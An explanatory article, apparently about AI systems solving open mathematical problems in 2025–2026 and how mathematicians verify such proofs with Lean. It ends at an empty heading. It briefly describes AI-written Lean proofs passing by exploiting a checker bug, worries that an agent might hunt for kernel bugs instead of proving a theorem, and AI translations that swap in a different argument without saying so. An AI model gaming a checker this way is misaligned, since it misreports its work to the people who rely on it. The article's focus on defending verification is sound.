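# AI and open mathematical problems: what counts as a breakthrough, who can judge it, and how fast progress is

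## Open problems, proofs and the AI results of 2025 and 2026

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that has no accepted answer. Some are curiosities that one person wrote down and hardly anyone looked at again, and others have occupied whole fields for a century. Since late 2025, AI systems have settled many open problems, at first minor ones and by November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on the prime numbers. It had been the most famous unsolved problem in all of mathematics, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Most of the systems are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write arguments and computer code.

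Mathematicians' reactions have ranged from indifference to despair, judging by The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people use "breakthrough" to mean several different things.

### Basic terms

A theorem is a statement that has a proof, which is a chain of steps that leads to it from accepted starting points and covers every case. The standard example is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of them. Any prime that divides this number is therefore missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

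A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians propose, and usually believe, but have not proved. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five smaller fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. This is a counterexample, an object that refutes a statement people had good reason to believe. Anyone with a calculator can check it, though it gives little idea of why Euler was wrong. An example is an object with a property people were looking for, whether or not anyone had believed that no such object existed. The number 6 is the sum of its smaller divisors, 1 + 2 + 3, which proves that such numbers exist.

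In many problems the goal is to find a number, and mathematicians make progress by proving bounds, which are limits on what that number can be. One such problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the whole plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 need three colours, so 3 is a lower bound. A honeycomb of suitably small hexagons in seven colours works, so 7 is an upper bound. Mathematicians have since raised the lower bound to 5. *FrontierMath Erdős*, an August 2026 paper by Adamczewski and Bloom that sets 68 hard problems as a test for AI, gives the answer as 5, 6 or 7, if the standard axioms of mathematics settle it at all.

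### How mathematicians receive a new result

Someone who has a proof normally posts it as a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has accepted it. Specialists, who may be few, then read it. In *Mathslopapocalypse*, Grossman (2026) recalls asking a mathematician in an obscure subfield how many people in the world could understand her work, and she replied, "Maybe 20 or 30." The proof's author also presents it in seminars, where the audience can interrupt, and submits the paper to a journal, whose editor asks one or more referees to go through it.

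First Proof, a 2026 project that tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research, followed journal practice in its second round. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions from four systems, with two or three referees per submission. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the referees considered novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness, and could ask for minor or major revisions where a proof had flaws.

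All this takes months at best and often more than a year. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for every higher power) in lectures in June 1993. Referees found a gap that summer. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it in September 1994, and the papers appeared in May 1995. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis and shared it with other mathematicians months before the AI proof came out. Williams reported on 24 November 2026 that they were still working through it.

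Mathematicians still have work to do after a journal accepts a proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that people must also explain a proof clearly, understand it, and eventually incorporate it into textbooks and broader theories.

### Two lists of problems

Two collections supply most of the problems discussed in arguments about AI and mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He paid for answers himself, from a token $10 to thousands of dollars for the problems he thought hard or important. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began gathering the problems on a website in early 2023, choosing the most sensible version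 where Erdős had been vague. On 3 August 2026 the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

AI companies adopted the site because it put scattered questions in one place, and because most of those questions belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done comparatively well. But it is an uneven measure of progress, because solving an Erdős problem can be a minor result or a major one. Bloom, who knows the list best, and Adamczewski write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, numbers 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers.

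The other list is short. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems and promised $1 million for the solution of each:

- the Riemann hypothesis;
- P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check;
- the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down;
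- the Yang–Mills problem, on the mathematical footing of the theory of particle forces;
- the Hodge conjecture, on which features of certain geometric spaces come from polynomial equations;
- the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, on the rational solutions of certain cubic equations;
- the Poincaré conjecture, on how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere.

Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in preprints of 2002 and 2003. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the prize in 2010, and he turned it down. The institute's rules require a proof to be published and then accepted by mathematicians over at least two years. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the institute had not yet recognised the new proof, which was then five days old.

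The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and its zeros are the inputs at which it equals zero. Some of these, called the trivial zeros, are easy to find. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them all on one vertical line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If it is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model, to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum proportion of nontrivial zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Even a bound of 100%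 would not have been a proof, because an infinite collection can contain exceptions that make up 0% of it.

### Language models and Lean

A language model works on an open problem by writing out a line of attack, following it until it succeeds or fails, and then trying another. At first, a person had to separate the correct steps from the wrong ones. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation method. The model kept returning wrong proofs that contained correct and useful steps. Ryu checked each proof, kept the sound parts and fed them back, and after about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. By the summer of 2026 much of this process could run unattended. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a model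 gets a command line, a text editor, algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. It can hand parts of the work to subagents, and it continues until it has a solution or has used up $300 or 72 hours.

Lean is a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in code, using definitions from Mathlib, a shared library on which most Lean proofs build. A program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The kernel cannot tell whether the statement in the code is faithful, meaning that it is exactly the statement people had in mind, so somebody has to compare the two. A correct argument may also be hard to put into Lean, because Mathlib still lacks many standard results. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper.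 One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both statement and proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### The results by date

Quanta dates the tipping point to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Those problems had known answers, but results on open questions followed within months.

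| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches by rewriting programs, report small improvements on 23 of 67 problems. |
| January 2026 | An undergraduate and a friend use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, a question about divisibility. |
| 20 May 2026 | An internal OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, on how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. |
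| 19 July 2026 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presents a counterexample, which Claude helped to find, to the Jacobian conjecture, on which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. |
| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in the version with forcing, where an outside force acts on the fluid. |
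| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI posts 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the product of work with Claude. |
| 23 November 2026 | Anthropic and then OpenAI release AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the unproved P ≠ NP. |

The effort and the number of failures behind each result vary widely, and often nobody outside the company knows them. The AlphaEvolve team reported on all 67 of its problems, including 36 on which the system only matched the best known result and a handful on which it fell short. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a selection and puts the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, but it does not give the number of problems tried. OpenAI did give that number for its October release, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's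 *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (2026) stresses how much human research came before them.

### What people mean by "a breakthrough"

Someone who asks whether one of these results is a breakthrough may be asking whether it is correct, whether it answers the question people had asked, whether it is new, how hard it was, whether it gets past a known obstacle, whether anyone understands it, or whether it is important. The other six questions matter much less if the result is wrong, and some results are. Grossman notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day and revised 14 more. Among correct results, a yes to one question is little help in predicting the answers to the others.

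Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with more than one technical meaning. An AI agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under a second, and under a third it was still open when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, the undergraduate behind the January result, posted an AI proof of problem 333 and presented it as the first of its kind. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

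A problem can stay open for fifty years because nobody tried to solve it, so age is a poor guide to difficulty. For some much-studied problems, mathematicians have a more reliable guide called a barrier, which is a theorem or well-supported argument that a whole class of methods cannot work. Any proof must then use something from outside that class.

Mathematicians can be certain that a proof is correct long before they understand it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) ran four separate machine checks on the Lean code, and all finished without an error. Rubinstein also drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of AI models. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but proved none of them outright.

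Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the proof is important partly because it makes those consequences theorems. Mathematicians also valued the problem because they expected its solution to require new ideas that they could use elsewhere. Four days after the release, Williams wrote that the code was still too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained such ideas.

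## How a proof is shown to be correct

Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof because people they trust read it and found nothing wrong. In November 2026 they accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read from beginning to end, because several computer programs had checked every step. Referees sometimes miss a faulty step in the proof of a true theorem. Programs can check every step correctly, but the formal statement they check may not be the one people meant to prove.

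### Refereeing

Journal referees, who are usually unpaid and anonymous, follow the overall argument, work through the steps that look doubtful, and ask the author to explain what they cannot reconstruct. Few check every line, and they normally trust the results that a paper cites. No researcher can verify everything that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know or from journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck".

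The errors that referees miss are often mundane. Zeilberger (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind project, which translated published papers into Lean, found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma (an intermediate result) in one of his papers. The lemma was true and the proof was easy to repair. Zeilberger guesses that the referees read the passage a little too fast because they already believed the lemma.

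Two famous proofs were much harder to referee. One was of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that if any maps needed more than four colours, the smallest of them would have to contain one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that it could not contain any of them. A referee could read the rest of the argument but had no practical way to redo the computation by hand. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to verify the proof, gave up, and produced a simpler one that still needed a computer.

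In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, in about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees reviewed it for the *Annals of Mathematics*. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales and a team of collaborators rewrote the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, finishing in 2014.

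According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Hales wanted to convince the world, whereas Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself. Scholze, a Fields Medalist (one of the highest honours in mathematics), had finished a proof so intricate that he was not certain it was right. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it was hard to know which other parts were affected when he changed one. He asked the Lean community to check the proof, and a team led by Johan Commelin found that it needed only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

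### What the kernel does

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in principle do this by hand, but there are far too many steps.

Lean's kernel checks every proof, however advanced, in steps about as small as those that show 2 + 2 = 4. Lean defines addition by two rules: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*m* + 1) is (*n* + *m*) + 1. The kernel can write the second 2 as 1 + 1, which turns the sum into (2 + 1) + 1. It then applies the rules again to get 3 + 1, which is what 4 means.

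Instead of writing out such steps one at a time, a person or an AI system writes short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an expression or split a problem into cases, and Lean expands each command into a long chain of elementary steps. The software that does this is large and may contain bugs, but this matters little because the kernel checks the finished chain regardless of how it was produced. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) give this as the reason the design suits proofs written by AI.

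A proof checked in Lean can be trusted only if Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking, is sound. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two accounts of bugs in the kernel, some of which could have let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent told to prove something hard might look for a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent do this unless asked to.

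In a discussion opened by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, another Lean user, Niels Voss, recalled the case of DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese model that writes Lean. Some of its published proofs were false because they exploited a bug outside the kernel. When a certain search command failed, Lean could fill the gap with "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing proof, without giving a warning. Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, and that list would have exposed the gap.

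The developers' main defence is to have several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. They have also built kernels with proofs of their own soundness. One is con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A false statement has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one, as long as set theory is free of contradictions.

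This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. To cause an error, a bug in that kernel would have to let a false soundness proof through and also affect the theorem being checked. De Moura, who created Lean, worries more about the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into a form a machine can run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with its own compiler. He called the result con-ron and proved that it follows the same algorithm.

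### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has for years urged colleagues to use Lean. On his blog, Xena, he set out what people should ask when they read that a computer has checked a proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) and the later Riemann certification, the four questions come to this:

- Does the statement in Lean say what the mathematicians' statement says?
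- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without an error?
- Does the code prove that statement, and not one that only looks like it?
- Do independent checkers accept the proof?

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because Lean requires only that a statement make grammatical sense.

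Anyone who knows Lean can spot that mistake in seconds. Other statements need thousands of lines of definitions before they can be written in Lean. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture ran to more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib did not yet contain the concepts it needed. Buzzard counted 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code did more, though a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought so.

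Compiling a large proof takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

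Whether the code proves the right statement is a separate question from whether the statement is right. A long file can redefine a familiar word, so that its last line reads like the theorem but means something else. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called Comparator for any proof that might be "malicious", a category that includes all AI-written proofs that no person has reviewed. Someone trustworthy writes a short file, called the challenge, that contains the statement without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms.

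### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 to 26 November 2026

The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib had long contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists and Lean experts had gone over. The definition excludes the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), as the classical statement does. It also excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and so assigns it one there. In December 2025, in the discussion that Rute began, Elliot Glazer had proposed a website where anyone could paste in a proof of this statement and get a verdict, because he thought it was one formal statement people had examined thoroughly.

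Alpöge's archive holds 175,187 files. Dozens of people compiled it, and the Lean community blog reports that they all got the same exported proof, a single file of elementary steps. That file is about 62 gigabytes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It contains no commands, so it cannot run hidden code on the computer that checks it. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the Mathlib files in the archive matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition.

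Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis and four related theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorems matched those in the file. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which nearly all of modern mathematics uses. Roughly, these allow mathematicians to treat equivalent statements as equal, to treat equivalent objects as equal, and to pick an element from any non-empty collection.

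Several kernels then checked the proof. Nanoda, which is written in Rust and independent of Lean's own kernel, took about 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche took just over 3 minutes. Lean4lean, another independent kernel, stopped on 5 of the 175,187 files because it reached its step limit, and it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest release of Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of con-leche supported it.

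The community's statement of 21 November expresses "full confidence" in the proof and lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file. The status reports describe less complete checking. The official kernel had replayed every file in the archive separately, but according to Maier, its run over the exported file was still unfinished the next morning. Buzzard was also waiting for the complete Comparator run. The unfinished runs mattered little, since other kernels had already accepted the whole file and none had rejected anything.

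On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. By the next day, Rubinstein had compiled it and compared it with the challenge. All six kernels that ship with Lean accepted it after five hours. By contrast, twelve referees had needed about four years to become 99% certain that the proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct.

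### A Navier–Stokes problem that took a few lines to solve

None of this helps if the statement is wrong. A discussion among Lean users in January 2026 showed how wrong a respectable-looking statement can be. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman (2026) asked about David Budden's claim to have a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. No complete proof had appeared, but Budden had named the formal statement he was using, which came from a public collection of Lean versions of the Millennium problems. Another participant, Tomas Skrivan, read the statement.

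The collection's version of the problem stated that either smooth solutions always last forever or there is always a breakdown. It described a solution by its velocity and pressure, the region of space where it holds, and the time *T* until which it lasts.

In the half about solutions that last forever, the code required *T* to be infinite. But elsewhere it defined *T* as a real number, which can't be infinite, so no solution could qualify.

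The flaw in the half about breakdown was that the code allowed a solution's region to be empty. The code defined a breakdown as a solution that ran until some time *T*, with no other solution running longer. The equations hold at every point of an empty region because it has no points. Mirek Olšák therefore took an arbitrary solution, emptied its region and added 1 to *T*. This always produced a longer-lasting solution, so by the code's definition no fluid could ever break down.

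Lean accepted his refutations of both halves, each only a few lines long. He posted the combined file as a complete solution of Navier–Stokes and jokingly invited people to invest in his AI company. The kernel had checked the proofs correctly, but the file contained no information about fluids.

Participants thought that whoever wrote the collection, possibly an AI system, had set a default value for the region and assumed that nobody could change it. Olšák also pointed out that a prize can go to someone who settles a question either way, but "the conjecture is true or the conjecture is false" is useless as a formal statement, because logic alone proves it. Skrivan wrote a replacement that followed the Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording, which lists four separate statements, and submitted it to Formal Conjectures, a collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Yaël Dillies, one of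 that project's reviewers, said in the same discussion that he had approved wrong statements the week before.

Jason Rute, the user who had called for standards the month before, worried about "the little theorems" that nobody else would look at. False proofs of Millennium problems did not worry him much, because so many people would examine them. Timothy Chow had made a similar distinction in December, saying that a referee would find it much harder to confirm that a Lean file matches some technical result in a preprint than to confirm that it states a famous conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal case for this kind of check.

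When a paper comes with both a written proof and a Lean proof, the two may not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean counts as successful as soon as Lean accepts the result, even if the system has replaced the argument with a different one without saying so. They report that this happened with the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026, so its Lean version does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (predicting whether a computer program will ever stop), which no program can solve for all cases.

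Their point about OpenAI's paper applies to the written argument, which may contain errors that the Lean code does not. It does not cast doubt on the theorem if the Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly. The impossibility result covers every possible text, but people can still read a particular statement and agree on what it means, as they did with Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

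### What a machine found in 15,000 pages

The classification of finite simple groups is very hard for human referees to check. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same, and every finite group breaks down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem sorts all the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case rested on an unfinished manuscript, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004.

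In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of 43.1 million lines. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote it in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports many problems in the published arguments. Most were small: typographical errors, mistakes in tables and conditions an author had forgotten to state. Another 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve.

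The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which lists the groups with a particular irregularity around their elements of order two (symmetries that undo themselves when applied twice). The classification needs that list to show that it is complete. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by another route.

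So the published proof of one of the most heavily used theorems in algebra contained a false step for forty years, although the theorem was true. Zeilberger's lemma and Scholze's theorem were also true, and the repairs were small. Experts seem to be better at recognising true theorems than at catching every faulty step. But specialists had strong reasons to believe these results, so these cases are weak evidence about papers that few people read.

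The machine-checked version could still be wrong if there are errors in the roughly 5,600 lines of code that define the objects in the theorem, including most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib lacks. As of the Xena discussion in November, Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked those definitions. He considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that they were right. If a definition omitted or garbled one of the groups, the list would be incomplete, the theorem would be false, and no proof would pass the kernel. This reasoning is weaker for a definition that accidentally lets in too much, since a looser list is easier to prove complete.

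### What a machine check settles

Almost anyone with the right computer can now check a proof of a theorem whose statement is already in Mathlib. Sutherland published the exported Riemann proof with instructions for checking it. The quickest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on a 64-thread machine. The person running it doesn't need to know number theory but does need some reason to trust the definition and the checkers. For ordinary research papers, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model check their own results, although someone still has to read the statements.

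Lean can certify a theorem whether or not anyone finds it interesting, even one as trivial as 17 + 18 = 35. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem established what Wiles and Taylor had already proved by 1995. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code and said that the result tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University and a former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that a journal has to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean helps only with correctness.

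## Whether the result answers the question that was asked, and whether it is new

To solve an open problem, a correct proof must also have fidelity, meaning that it answers the question as the asker meant it, and novelty, meaning that nobody had already answered it. In a stronger sense, novelty also requires the proof to contain an idea that nobody had used for that purpose. Lean's kernel does not check for fidelity or novelty.

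### What Erdős meant by problem 124

In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the problem starts with three lists of powers: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 1, 7, 49 and so on. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. Erdős asked this about any collection of bases *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

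The answer is yes, and the proof takes a few lines. Merge the lists in increasing order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. If no entry is larger than 1 plus the sum of the entries before it, each new entry extends the unbroken run of totals that the earlier ones can make, so every whole number can eventually be made. The condition on the fractions guarantees that no entry is too large. If the next entry is *x*, the powers of *d* smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), and adding these amounts over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1.

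Nguyễn (2025) opened a discussion among Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. In it, Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, accepted that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one, from a 1996 paper he wrote with three colleagues, leaves the smallest powers, including 1, out of the lists. The short proof fails there because the run of totals cannot start without the 1s. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which appears in two obscure problem collections from 1997.

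Bloom wondered whether Erdős had known the easy solution and had miswritten the harder question he meant to ask. He called this pure speculation and pointed to some weak evidence against it. The four authors did not mention the easy argument in 1996, so they may have overlooked it.

In practice Bloom decides what Erdős meant by comparing the sources, and other mathematicians can object on the site's forum. No institution has the authority to rule on it. When news of the proof arrived, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the wording "before everyone goes crazy", and for someone to check that no published paper already contained the answer. Another participant, Joseph Myers, noted that people can often reword a question to keep the intended idea and rule out the easy solution. A problem can therefore be solved as printed but still open as intended, as number 124 was after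 Aristotle's proof.

### The official question about fluids

The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) considers only complete solutions to a Millennium problem as defined in the problem's official description, and decides at its "sole discretion" whether a solution has answered the questions in that description. These rules did not prevent an argument about the Navier–Stokes problem, because the official question is broader than the one many specialists had in mind.

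The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of a fluid. A parcel speeds up, slows down or turns because of the pressure around it, the friction between it and its neighbours (viscosity) and any external force, such as gravity. The equations also require the fluid to be incompressible, so as much fluid must flow into any region as flows out.

A flow is smooth if its velocity, its pressure and all their rates of change vary without jumps or kinks. A smooth flow blows up if its speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. A real fluid, which consists of molecules, cannot do this. Blow-up would therefore show that the equations stop describing fluids under some conditions, though it would have no immediate practical consequences.

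Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | External force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unlimited | none | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever. |
| B | repeats periodically in all three directions | none | The same as A. |
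| C | unlimited | smooth | For some smooth start and some smooth force, no smooth flow of bounded energy lasts for ever. |
| D | repeats periodically in all three directions | smooth | For some smooth start and some smooth force, no smooth flow lasts for ever. |

The official problem allows a force, but only in a proof of breakdown. Fefferman's stated reason was to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". A and C could both be true, because a fluid might stay smooth for ever without a force but blow up under a carefully chosen one. A proof of C would therefore leave A undecided.

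### What OpenAI proved in September 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved statement C, and D along with it. OpenAI had given statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that makes the top speed of an initially resting fluid grow without limit as time approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time.

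Without the word "smooth", the result would be almost worthless. Anyone can write down an incompressible flow that blows up, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over the external force, so that the equations hold by construction. But that force normally becomes infinite along with the flow, and it is not surprising that an infinite force can produce infinite speed. The difficulty is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth through the moment of blow-up.

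OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes along it, and the spinning core thins faster than it shortens. Whenever the time remaining falls to a hundredth of what it was, the core's radius falls to a tenth and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Its volume shrinks roughly a thousandfold, so its energy falls to about a tenth despite the higher speed.

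In the ring where this core meets the calmer fluid outside, the leftover force becomes infinite. To cancel the infinite part, the proof adds a sequence of small ripples to the ring. A tiny external force starts each ripple, the shearing motion around the core amplifies it, and viscosity later damps it. While they last, the ripples carry momentum in and out in the pattern needed for the cancellation. Further corrections remove the smaller errors, and the force that remains is smooth.

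About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted results obtained with Alpöge and several AI models. They proved blow-up with a smooth force for three related systems, including the three-dimensional Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow, they held back a fourth result, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, because Lean had not finished checking it.

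Their approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, who had been able to produce a blow-up only with a rough force. Tao (2026) explains that the method adds small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow, one after another. The slower motion amplifies each correction so that it dominates the flow by the time the next one is added.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had turned to forcing after hearing about this work. OpenAI acknowledged that a rumour had prompted its effort, denied seeing any of the work, and conceded priority on the forced Euler equations.

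### Does the force matter?

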